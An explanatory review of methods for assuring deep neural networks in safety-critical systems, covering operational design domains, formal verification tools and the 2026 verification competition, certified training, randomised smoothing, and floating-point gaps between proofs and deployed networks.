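# Methods for Inspecting, Testing and Repairing Deep Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Systems

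## Why trained networks need their own kinds of safety evidence

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with many layers of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer sets by training on examples. Engineers use these networks for tasks whose rules they cannot write down, especially recognising things in camera images. Networks now help to steer cars and read medical scans, and developers are preparing them for aircraft. These systems are safety-critical, meaning that their failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage. The industries that build them have long-established ways of showing that a product is safe, but these depend on somebody having designed the behaviour of each part. Nobody designs a trained network's behaviour in this way, so engineers need other kinds of evidence that it is safe.

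### What a network is and how training fixes its behaviour

A network passes numbers from layer to layer. The first layer holds the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each unit in the next layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. One common function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), keeps positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives a toy network with two inputs. If the inputs are 0 and 1, a unit with weights 4 and 1 produces 4 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. Another unit, with weights 0 and −2, produces −2, which the ReLU replaces with 0. The last layer has one unit for each possible answer, and the network chooses the answer whose unit has the largest value.

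A network for camera images works the same way with millions of weights. During training, a program feeds it examples with known answers, measures the error with a formula called the loss, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats. Engineers choose the layers, the examples and the loss, but Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that the training process, not the designers, mostly determines what the network picks out of an image. They add that a standard loss does not account for danger, so mistaking a person for road is penalised no more than mistaking a bus for a truck. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) note in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that two training runs on the same examples can produce different networks, which makes it hard to reuse an earlier safety assessment.

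Once training stops, a network's function is fixed, so the same image always produces the same answer, right or wrong. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) bases a method for setting safety targets on this point. Unlike a worn part, which breaks down at random, a trained network fails on the same inputs every time, and chance affects only which inputs it receives.

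### Where ordinary safety engineering stops working

Conventional safety engineering starts from the hazards, derives requirements from them, and traces each requirement through the design to code that a reviewer can read. A reviewer can find the few lines that implement a rule such as "brake when a collision is less than four seconds away", but no line in a pedestrian detector implements "recognise a child in a raincoat". The code that runs the network only does arithmetic, and it would be the same if the network were trained to classify animals instead.

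Salay and colleagues reviewed the software techniques in ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, and found that about 40% of the 34 techniques for individual software units do not apply to learned components. For example, a ban on using one variable name for two purposes cannot be applied to a table of weights. Other techniques, such as walking through the code with colleagues, need adapting, while some, such as testing at boundary values and deliberately injecting faults, apply directly. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of verification for machine learning in cars, also concludes that certain requirements of the standard cannot apply to learned units. Code coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run, illustrates the problem because a single image runs practically every line of a network's code, whatever the output.

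The larger gap is the lack of a complete specification, a precise statement of which outputs are allowed for which inputs. Developers use a set of training images instead, and such a set is always incomplete. Salay and colleagues ask, "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" Part of one can be written. For example, a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, so a simple check can reject detections that are taller. But they suspect that people themselves understand such categories partly through examples. If so, no complete set of rules is available, and learning may be the only way to build the function. Requiring a conventionally specified program would then mean doing without the function.

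Safety engineering also relies on failure rates, which need rethinking for networks. In civil aviation, Pai explains, engineers set an allowable failure rate for hardware but not for software. Because software does not wear out, the rules instead require more rigorous development the more harm an error could do. A network does not wear out either, but its developers know in advance that it will sometimes be wrong. Pai therefore defines its probability of failure as the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs on which it errs. This figure depends on both the network and where it is used, so moving the network to a city with different street scenes changes its failure rate even though its weights stay the same.

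The required failure rates are also very different from the figures that machine learning researchers usually report. For the most critical systems, *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* (Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, 2023) gives a rate of about one dangerous failure per billion hours, or one in some 114,000 years, and contrasts it with the 99% accuracy considered excellent for a network. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) cites one failure per 100 million driving hours for road vehicles. These figures are hard to compare with accuracy, which is measured per image rather than per hour. At ten images a second, a 1% error rate means 360 wrong answers an hour, but nearly all of them are harmless, such as a missed pedestrian on a distant pavement or a miss corrected a tenth of a second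 later. Accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe or unsafe.

### Insufficiencies, and the conditions a system is meant for

Engineers call a weakness of this sort an insufficiency, meaning a property of the trained network that can lead to a hazard even though nothing has broken. A newer car standard, ISO 21448, covers such cases, and Abrecht and colleagues at the supplier Bosch follow its chain of cause and effect. A triggering condition in the world, such as a stop sign of a design absent from the training images, combines with an insufficiency in the network to produce a wrong output, and the car may drive on. The wrong output can also be harmless. If the network mistakes the new sign for another sign that also requires stopping, the car stops. Abrecht and colleagues list fourteen sources of insufficiency in four groups: the open world, the data, the nature of networks,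 and the way people evaluate them. They start from sources because very different causes can produce the same missed sign, and each needs a different remedy.

Whether a situation counts against a system depends on the conditions the system is meant to work in. Its operational design domain (ODD) states these conditions, such as road types, weather, speeds and time of day. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) draw three nested regions. The outermost is the world, which contains everything the system could meet. Inside it is the ODD, and inside the ODD is the region the network has learned, which never quite fills the ODD and has holes in it.

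The paper's example is a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign lies outside the operational design domain (ODD), so the car's safety claims never covered it. A rare European sign lies inside the ODD but outside the learned region, because it appears in too few training images. A third sign may have adequate data but still fall into a hole in the learned region, because the developers chose the training settings with the best overall score and the network failed to learn that sign. The driver notices no difference between the three cases, but each needs a different response from the engineer. The first calls for a way to recognise that the car has left its ODD, the second for more data, and the third for different training.

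A list of permitted conditions (the ODD) cannot protect a network by itself, because people write it in words like "rain" and "motorway", while the network receives pixels. A scene can meet every condition in the ODD and still be an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike those the training data represent (the in-distribution inputs). When the whole mix of inputs differs from the training data, engineers call this distribution shift. In one common form, the correct answer for each image stays the same but some kinds of image become more frequent, as when a car drives at night using a network trained on daytime pictures. Hodge and colleagues also mention unexpected amounts of fog and a camera that has begun to blur. The world also changes. Abrecht and colleagues observe that many datasets contain no electric scooters, so a detector would generally class their riders as pedestrians, who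 move quite differently.

### How the surveys sort the methods

A safety mechanism is any method that detects, measures or reduces an insufficiency. Hundreds exist, and several surveys classify them. The broadest comes from the German car industry. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht et al., 2021) classifies the methods into nine families. It grew out of KI Absicherung, a publicly funded project on the safety of perception in automated driving. Its roughly forty authors come from manufacturers including Volkswagen, BMW, Audi and Opel, suppliers such as Bosch, Continental and ZF, and universities and research institutes.

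| Family | Weakness it targets | Typical method |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset optimisation | Poor results on scenes unlike the training data | Searching for rare cases and adding them |
| Robust training | Sensitivity to ordinary disturbances and new surroundings | Changing the loss |
| Adversarial attacks | Errors from small, deliberate changes to the input | Finding such changes and training against them |
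| Interpretability | Behaviour that nobody can explain | Marking the pixels that drove an answer |
| Uncertainty | Overconfidence, especially on unfamiliar inputs | Correcting the stated confidence |
| Aggregation | Errors of a single network or a single video frame | Combining several networks or frames |
| Verification | Lack of assurance about required behaviour | Proving a property, or testing for it systematically |
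| Architecture | Limited accuracy and speed | Sharing layers between several tasks |
| Compression | Answers that come too late on small computers | Removing unimportant weights |

The boundaries between these families are loose. *The path to secure AI*, a later summary from the Lamarr Institute by some of the same authors, merges the second and third families and lists eight. It also shows why average figures can mislead within a family. If a detector finds every woman and no man, and reports 50% confidence each time, its confidence is correct on average but useless for judging any particular person.

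Huang and colleagues group 202 papers into verification, testing, adversarial attack and defence, and interpretability. They start from what a certifying authority would need, so they put more emphasis than the German survey on how much assurance each kind of method provides. Verification must provide a guarantee, while testing provides none but works on large networks. Attacks and defences are instructive but do not provide the clear assurance that certification requires. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues instead classify AI by where it is used: inside the product, in systems that keep learning during operation, or in tools that help engineers with development.

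Houben and colleagues wrote that most mechanisms in their catalogue address only one particular insufficiency, so a safety argument for a complex system will usually need several. They added that neither these methods nor future extensions of them will make systems safe on their own, because nobody can fully quantify the real-world context. Engineers would also need practical experience in combining the methods and turning the results into an argument. Mechanisms can interfere with one another, so a detector may be unsafe even if each mechanism works separately. The survey cites work in which careless compression made networks easier to attack, and Abrecht and colleagues warn that training against attacks can reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

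### An example: a pedestrian detector that triggers the brakes

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built SMIRK, an open-source system that detects pedestrians and triggers emergency braking for a car in a driving simulator. When the car's radar reports an object less than four seconds from collision, the latest camera image goes to a network that decides whether the object is a pedestrian. Further checks reject images unlike the training data and implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The car brakes if the network detects a pedestrian and the checks don't reject the result.

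Such a system can do harm by missing a pedestrian or by braking when none is there. A miss may be fatal, although an attentive driver can still brake. The driver has practically no chance to intervene when the system brakes by mistake. SMIRK's ODD is deliberately narrow: a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, a speed of at most 70 km/h, no other traffic and no more than one pedestrian. Even there, Borg and colleagues allowed the network a miss rate of up to 7% for pedestrians within 50 metres and a false detection rate of up to 0.1% per image.

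Much of the gap between these percentages and one failure in 100 million hours disappears once we count only the misses that occur when somebody is in the way. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) applies this reasoning to cars following one another on German motorways, multiplying the rate of misses by the share of driving time in which a miss would cause a collision. For the pedestrian detector, suppose that a person steps into the car's path once in 10,000 hours of driving, that the driver never helps, and that the detector may account for every failure the target permits. The detector may then miss one such person in 10,000. The assumed frequency is only an illustration, and the target is also a choice. Oboril and colleagues estimate that human drivers on German motorways have a severe accident about every 130,000 hours, and propose that automated cars should do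 10 to 100 times better. A target of one collision in a million hours would let the detector miss one person in 100.

One in 10,000 is still much stricter than 7%, but a system can close the gap by combining several camera images. Pai calculates this for a system that warns taxiing aircraft of no-entry signs and may miss 2 signs in 10,000 taxi operations. The system looks at twelve successive images and accepts a sign if the network finds it in at least six, so a network that misses the sign in 10% of single images is good enough. Under the same rule, the pedestrian detector would overlook about 5 people in 100,000, which is well within its allowance.

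All this depends on Pai's stated assumption that the misses are independent of one another. Successive frames of a pedestrian in a dark coat look almost alike, and a fixed network tends to repeat its mistake. If all twelve frames always failed together, the detector would overlook one person in ten, a thousand times the acceptable rate. The tolerance for false detections that cause ghost braking is even smaller, because any image can produce one. At ten images a second, a false-detection rate of 0.1% per image would cause 36 false alarms an hour if the camera worked alone, which is a good reason to have the radar trigger the camera check.

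Different kinds of evidence about a pedestrian detector support claims of different strength. A mathematical proof covers every input in a stated set, but that set is usually far smaller than the set of all scenes on a country road. A benchmark experiment gives an error rate that is valid for images like those collected, and can also show how much fog, deliberate tampering or an unfamiliar scene degrades the result. Inspecting the network's internals may reveal that it responds to the zebra crossing instead of the person. Testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain, and comparing the network before and after a repair shows whether the repair introduced new faults. Trials of monitors and backup systems measure how often these catch the detector's errors in time. Field records document real accidents, but they accumulate slowly. A safety case combines such evidence into one argument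 that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and shows which steps rest on judgement.

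## Mathematical proofs about a trained network

A proof about a trained network can cover infinitely many inputs, while a test covers only one. This is possible because a trained network is a fixed formula, so a computer can calculate limits on its output for a whole set of inputs. Programs called verifiers search for such proofs automatically. They can prove that small networks with a few physical inputs, such as distances and speeds, obey useful safety rules. For networks that read camera images, the proofs usually cover only tiny changes to individual pictures.

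### The verification problem

A verification problem consists of a network f, a set X of inputs and a specification of the allowed outputs. The question is whether f(x) is allowed for every x in X. In practice, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, verifiers look for a counterexample, an input in X whose output violates the specification. Finding one shows that the network violates the specification on X, and proving that none exists shows that the network satisfies it.

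The most studied specification is local robustness, which requires the network to give the same answer for every image within a distance ε of one it classifies correctly. Under the usual measure of distance, each colour value in the image may change by up to ε, independently of the others. Colour values normally run from 0 to 255, so ε = 1/255 allows each to move by one step, which nobody would notice. But a picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and three choices for each give more than 10^1,400 pictures, too many to test. A proof only needs to show that, for all of these images, the output for the correct class stays above the output for every other class.

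### Bounding the output

The simplest verifiers use intervals. They start with the range of each input and work out the range of each unit, layer by layer. A weighted sum is largest when every input with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every input with a negative weight is at its lower limit, and it is smallest when these limits are swapped.

Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and the output y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). It satisfies the specification y ≤ 1.5, because y equals |x| and never exceeds 1. But interval arithmetic cannot prove this. Each ReLU unit ranges from 0 to 1, so adding their intervals gives an upper bound of 2 for y. This bound is too loose because the calculation treats the units as independent, when in fact both depend on x and one is always 0 when the other is 1.

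Such losses accumulate with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced tighter bounds with intervals in parts of some networks to save memory. This moved the final bounds by up to 5.6 in networks with four layers and by up to 792 in one with six layers, which makes the six-layer network's bounds useless.

Linear relaxation encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, which preserves each unit's dependence on the shared input. If a unit's input z ranges from a negative l to a positive u, then ReLU(z) is at most u(z − l)/(u − l), the line joining the two ends of its graph, and at least λz for any slope λ between 0 and 1. In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, which proves the specification. CROWN, a widely used method, combines such bounds layer by layer from the output back to the input. Its successor,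 α-CROWN, also adjusts the slopes λ to tighten the result.

If z cannot change sign, the ReLU is a straight line over the whole range and needs no approximation. Only units whose input may be positive or negative need one. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* that as ε increases, the number of these units grows rapidly and the lines fit less closely. More precise relaxations exist, but the tightest family is too slow for networks with more than about 10,000 units, while linear bounds work on networks with millions.

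Interval and linear bounds are both sound, meaning that a verifier that uses them never reports a false property as proved. They are also incomplete, meaning that if the bounds are too loose, the verifier returns "unknown" and the engineer learns nothing about whether the network is safe.

### Splitting the problem into cases

Branch and bound resolves many of these unknowns by dividing the set of inputs. In the example, the verifier can split at x = 0. For x ≥ 0, the second unit is 0 and the first equals x, so y ≤ 1. For x ≤ 0, the units' roles are reversed, and again y ≤ 1. Plain intervals are enough to prove the bound in each case, and the two cases cover every input.

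Larger problems need repeated splits. In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) work through a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 whose output should never fall below −2.5. The first set of bounds allowed a violation, but the suspected counterexample met the specification when run through the real network, so it was a false alarm caused by the approximation. They split the problem according to the sign of one ReLU's input and got two more false alarms, so they split both parts again. Of the four resulting parts, two were provably safe, one gave another false alarm, and the last contained a genuine counterexample, which ended the search. Zhang and colleagues then showed that first examining the parts that seem most likely to contain a counterexample can make such searches up to 80 times faster.

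Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks, so it always reaches an answer given enough time. But n undecided units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, so the search may reach its time limit before it finishes. Current tools calculate bounds for up to hundreds of thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor, and the processor's memory then becomes the practical limit.

### Why no verifier is always fast

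*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argued that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is easy to check, by running it through the network, but finding one can be very hard, and no known method is fast in every case.

The argument turns a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "a or b or not c". Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not c" becomes 1 − c. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the three parts of a clause, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) equals 1 when at least one part is true and 0 when none is. A final unit adds up these values for all the clauses. Extra units rule out inputs between 0 and 1, so with n clauses the output can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier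 that was fast on every network would therefore also solve every such puzzle quickly.

*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the difficulty remains for networks with just one layer and simple specifications. Its extended version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), adds a limit, missing from the original argument, on how long the numbers in a counterexample need to be. These results concern the worst case, and the networks engineers train are often much easier to verify, as the first large application showed.

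### Proofs about an aircraft collision-avoidance system

The ACAS Xu system advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is hard to fit on certified aircraft hardware, and explored replacing it with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five options: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. Earlier versions of the system were tested in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues pointed out that simulations cannot rule out a fault between the tested points.

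The verifier Reluplex extends a standard algorithm for linear equations and inequalities. It treats the values before and after each ReLU as separate variables, temporarily allows pairs that don't match the ReLU function, and repairs them one at a time. It splits a unit into cases only after five repair attempts. In many runs, only about 10% of the units had to be split.

Reluplex proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in a specified region where the other aircraft is directly ahead. It also proved a rule about the score of "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. This rule held for 41 networks, while four runs timed out. Checking it took about 110 hours of computing and 1.5 million splits. The number of splits is far below the 2³⁰⁰ cases that a single network could need in theory.

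One rule stated that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scored advice when the other aircraft is far away. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks the researchers tested. They judged the behaviour acceptable and the rule at fault, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. Another counterexample exposed a real disagreement between a network and the original table, and the researchers planned to correct the network by retraining it.

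Katz and colleagues also tested one network's local robustness at five arbitrary inputs. At three, the network was robust to any change of up to 0.1 (on its internal scale), but at the other two, robustness failed somewhere between 0.025 and 0.05. Robustness at one input is therefore a poor guide to robustness at another. They could prove robustness for all inputs at once only on small networks.

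### The 2026 verification competition

Verifiers have improved greatly since then. At an annual competition in 2026, three tools each settled all 186 standard questions about the ACAS Xu networks within the limit of 116 seconds per question, often in a few seconds (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

Tool developers and other researchers propose the benchmarks, and the organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions, each made up of a network, a specification and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and running out of time scores zero. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation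 must produce a counterexample, which the organisers check by running it through the network.

| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
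| Bright | 1000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and settled 94% of the questions. It also won in 2025, when *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked only seven tools. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced a new entry, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It came close to winning and had no recorded errors. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without branch and bound. It found nearly as many counterexamples as the leaders but only about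 a quarter as many proofs, which gives a rough idea of how much branch and bound contributes.

The column of wrong answers is easy to misread because it includes counterexamples that were missing or failed the organisers' check. Agate's developer attributes its errors of this kind to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Such an error wastes an engineer's time, whereas a false proof could put an unsafe network on the road. False proofs are also harder to catch, because somebody must know the right answer or another tool must find a counterexample. On one benchmark, ACT reported 200 proofs out of 200, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, so a false proof there would almost certainly have gone undetected, and ACT gave wrong answers elsewhere. SobolBox's "proofs" rest on sampling and its developer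 calls them unsound, but the table still includes 204 of them.

Two benchmarks address this weakness. One encodes logic puzzles with known answers, and the other hides counterexamples where the usual search methods rarely find them. α,β-CROWN's single error occurred on the second benchmark. In the longer term, the organisers want every tool to output proofs that an independent program can check. Rounding errors in computer arithmetic can also invalidate a proof.

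The image networks in the competition vary greatly in size, but most are far from what a car would use:

- The benchmark with the disputed 200 proofs uses two small vision transformers, a type of network that compares patches of an image with one another. They have about 70,000 weights and classify only 60% and 62% of ordinary test images correctly. The proofs cover changes of ε = 1/255.
- VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, has 138 million weights. Its 18 questions range from changes to a single pixel value to changes to all 150,528, and α,β-CROWN proved every one.
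- A simplified version of the object detector YOLO takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. The specification requires at least one box to keep reporting the same object with enough confidence. The winner proved 66 of 72 cases.
- Three networks that recognise German traffic signs use weights restricted mostly to +1 and −1. Two of them are more than 95% accurate, yet no tool proved any of the 45 robustness questions, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36.

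Network size alone is therefore a poor measure of progress. A proof about a huge network may cover only a very small set of inputs. In a benchmark for indoor robots, for example, the tools proved that the network's answer holds when the camera moves, but in some cases the movement was only a hundredth of a millimetre. An attempt to prove a property of a small network may also fail because the property is false.

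### Training networks to be provable

Engineers can also train a network in a way that makes it easier to verify. In certified training, the program calculates bounds on the network's output for all images within a distance ε of each training image. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss for the worst output that these bounds allow. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses a typical schedule, in which ε grows from zero to 8/255 over the first 100 rounds of training and stays there for another 100.

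The usual measure of success is certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the network gives the correct answer for every input in the allowed set. Ladner and colleagues report these results for one type of seven-layer network, trained with a recent method. CIFAR-10 contains small images of ten kinds of object, and TinyImageNet has 200 kinds.

| Images and ε | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unresolved after 1,000 seconds |
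|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

In the first row, the network classifies 17.5% of the images correctly without the verifier proving them robust. The verifier ran out of time on 6.58%, so about 11% have real counterexamples. Making the network wider raised ordinary accuracy to 85.37% but lowered certified accuracy to 60.28%, partly because the verifier then timed out on more than 14% of the questions. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also reports accuracy under a strong attack, which is a search for damaging changes. This accuracy can never be lower than certified accuracy, and the true share of robust images lies between the two.

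The second row shows that a larger radius reduces accuracy on undisturbed pictures. The network gets 43% of them wrong, which makes it useless in a car, whatever a verifier can prove about the rest. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) notes that a different approach, which limits how fast the network's output can change as its input changes, gets the best results at 8/255.

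### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier without analysing the original network's internals. The new classifier adds random noise to the image many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy, and chooses the most frequent answer. Nearly identical images produce nearly identical collections of noisy copies, so the vote cannot change abruptly between them. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) gives the standard form, which uses bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise with standard deviation σ. Distance here means ordinary geometric distance, the square root of the sum of all squared changes.

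The guaranteed radius is R = σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹ converts p into a number of standard deviations. Moving the image by a distance d reduces that number by at most d/σ, so the winner keeps more than half the votes whenever d is less than R.

*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* uses a σ of 0.25 in its experiments. The program chooses an answer from 100 noisy copies and estimates p from 10,000 more, allowing a 0.1% chance that the estimate is too high. If p is 0.9, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, p is at most 0.9993 and the radius at most about 0.8. If p is below one half, the classifier gives no answer. On a CIFAR-10 picture, a distance of 0.25 allows a change of little more than one brightness step in every colour value, or of 64 steps in a single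 value.

The original network must have learned to cope with noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) uses CIFAR-10 to compare variants of randomized smoothing that measure the sum of all changes to the colour values. Without noisy training images, certified accuracy is around 10%, the same as guessing. With them, the best earlier method reaches 69.8% for a total change of 0.5 and 29.2% for 3. The paper's own method scores above 80% at both, but it replaces the network with a linear approximation around each image, so its figures are not the same kind of guarantee.

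Smoothing works with networks of any design, but its guarantee holds only with high probability and applies to the vote, not to the original network. The vote also requires a lot of computation. A camera system that processed ten images a second, using 10,000 copies of each, would have to run its network 100,000 times a second.

### Images outside the sample

All these image proofs start from particular collected pictures. Suppose a verifier has proved that a detector finds the pedestrian in each of 1,000 photographs, even if every colour value changes by up to 2/255. The next photograph from the car will almost certainly differ from all 1,000 by more than that, because many pixels change by far more than 2/255 when the pedestrian takes a single step. The proofs therefore don't establish anything about whether the detector will find the pedestrian in the new photograph.

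The certified accuracy of 66.04%, measured on 10,000 test images, can still support a statistical estimate for new images. If the test images are a random sample of those the network will process, the share of future images with the same protection is very likely between 65% and 67%. This is a stronger result than ordinary accuracy because it allows for the worst small change to each image, but it depends just as much on the sample being representative. Fog or a new camera can invalidate the estimate, and the proofs cannot be used to detect this.

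*Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) derives statistical upper limits on a network's error rate over all images from the same source as its data, including unseen ones. The limit is 12.4% for one CIFAR-10 network and 44.6% for a harder collection with 100 classes. Because the limit applies to the average over all these images, it cannot identify the ones on which the network fails. It also doesn't cover deliberately altered images or images from a different source.

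Running the verifier in a car on each new picture as it arrives would be difficult because hard cases still take many minutes. A more fundamental problem is that nobody has labelled the new picture, so the verifier can prove that the network's answer stays the same for all similar pictures, but not that the answer is right. If the detector misses a man in a dark coat, the proof may only show that it would also miss him if the pixels were slightly different.

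A proof can cover a whole situation only when people can describe that situation in numbers, and no such description exists for pedestrians in camera images. The five inputs of the ACAS Xu networks are physical quantities, so "directly ahead" can be written as a range of angles and distances. The competition also includes control systems with two to six inputs, for which several tools proved safety properties over the entire range of states.

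One benchmark tries to address this with a second network, which takes the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings, and generates the corresponding camera image. The network under test then estimates the distance from the image. A proof over a range of these five numbers covers every image the generator can produce from that range, including images that differ in thousands of pixels. The best tools settled 20 of the benchmark's 21 questions, with 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples. The proofs apply to real roads only as far as the generated images resemble real camera images, which engineers have to establish by other means.

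## From a proof about the network to a claim about the running system

A verifier proves a property of a formula, but the running system differs from that formula. Its computer rounds numbers, and its actions change what its sensors pick up next. If it has a camera, nobody can list all the images it will receive. The specification may also leave out something that matters. Researchers have developed methods for dealing with each of these gaps, but each method adds assumptions that engineers must check separately.

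### Rounding and the order of computation

Most verifiers prove properties of a network calculated with exact numbers, but computers store a limited number of digits and round after each step. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 2²⁴ gives 2²⁴ again, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0, while the more precise 64-bit format gives 1. The order of the operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both formats. Each unit in a network may add up hundreds of products, in an order that depends on the processor, the software and even the number of images processed together.

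Verifiers that allow for rounding in their own calculations produce bounds that contain the exact answer. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that these bounds can still miss the answer that the deployed computer produces. To demonstrate this, they added units containing sums like the ones above to a network that reads handwritten digits. When such a sum comes out differently, the network switches to wrong answers. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another classified 0.11% correctly when a graphics processor received the images one at a time and 98.11% when it received them in batches of ten.

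The researchers then tried ten verifier set-ups, including several based on β-CROWN, a component of the competition winner α,β-CROWN. All ten missed both the switch triggered by precision and the best-hidden switch triggered by order, although the second never activated in any of the eight computing environments tested.

The experiment shows that a proof gives no protection against a supplier who tampers with a network. Because somebody has to plant such switches on purpose, it doesn't show that ordinary networks change their behaviour so drastically. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) provide milder evidence in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. They translated networks from an earlier verification competition into C programs and reran the counterexamples that verifiers had found using exact arithmetic. For 206 of 208 false properties, a counterexample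 still worked. They could not check the proofs in the same way.

Szász and colleagues say that a verifier's bounds would hold for the running system provided that the deployed computer always uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding, and the verifier follows them exactly. They do not offer a verifier whose proofs apply to the running system.

Another approach is to verify the program itself, using tools built for ordinary software. These tools can catch faults that don't appear in exact arithmetic. For example, the function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of the ReLU, should never fall as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic it is 0.9375 at x = 15 but slightly less at x = 15.000003.

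Manino and colleagues ran eight software verifiers on 912 such problems with known answers, allowing 15 minutes for each. On average, the tools gave the right answer for 11% and a wrong one for 3%. The most productive tool, CBMC, got 371 right and 121 wrong, while ESBMC got 162 right and none wrong. The tools did best on single layers with at most ten inputs, where they averaged 42% correct. On 296 questions about small control networks from the earlier competition, CBMC answered 80 correctly and the other seven tools answered none. Progress has been uneven. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 problems but made ten errors, while the 2026 version solved 114 and made none. For now, engineers can prove properties of the exact program only for very small networks.

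### When the output changes the next input

The ACAS Xu proofs concern one piece of advice at a time. They do not show that two aircraft stay apart, because each piece of advice changes the aircraft's course and therefore the network's next input. To cover a whole encounter, engineers also need equations for the plant, the physical system under control.

Reachability analysis covers the network and the plant together. It starts with a set of possible states, such as a range of positions and speeds, and bounds the network's outputs for that set. It then calculates a set containing every state the plant could reach before the network's next output, and repeats both steps from that set. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period covered.

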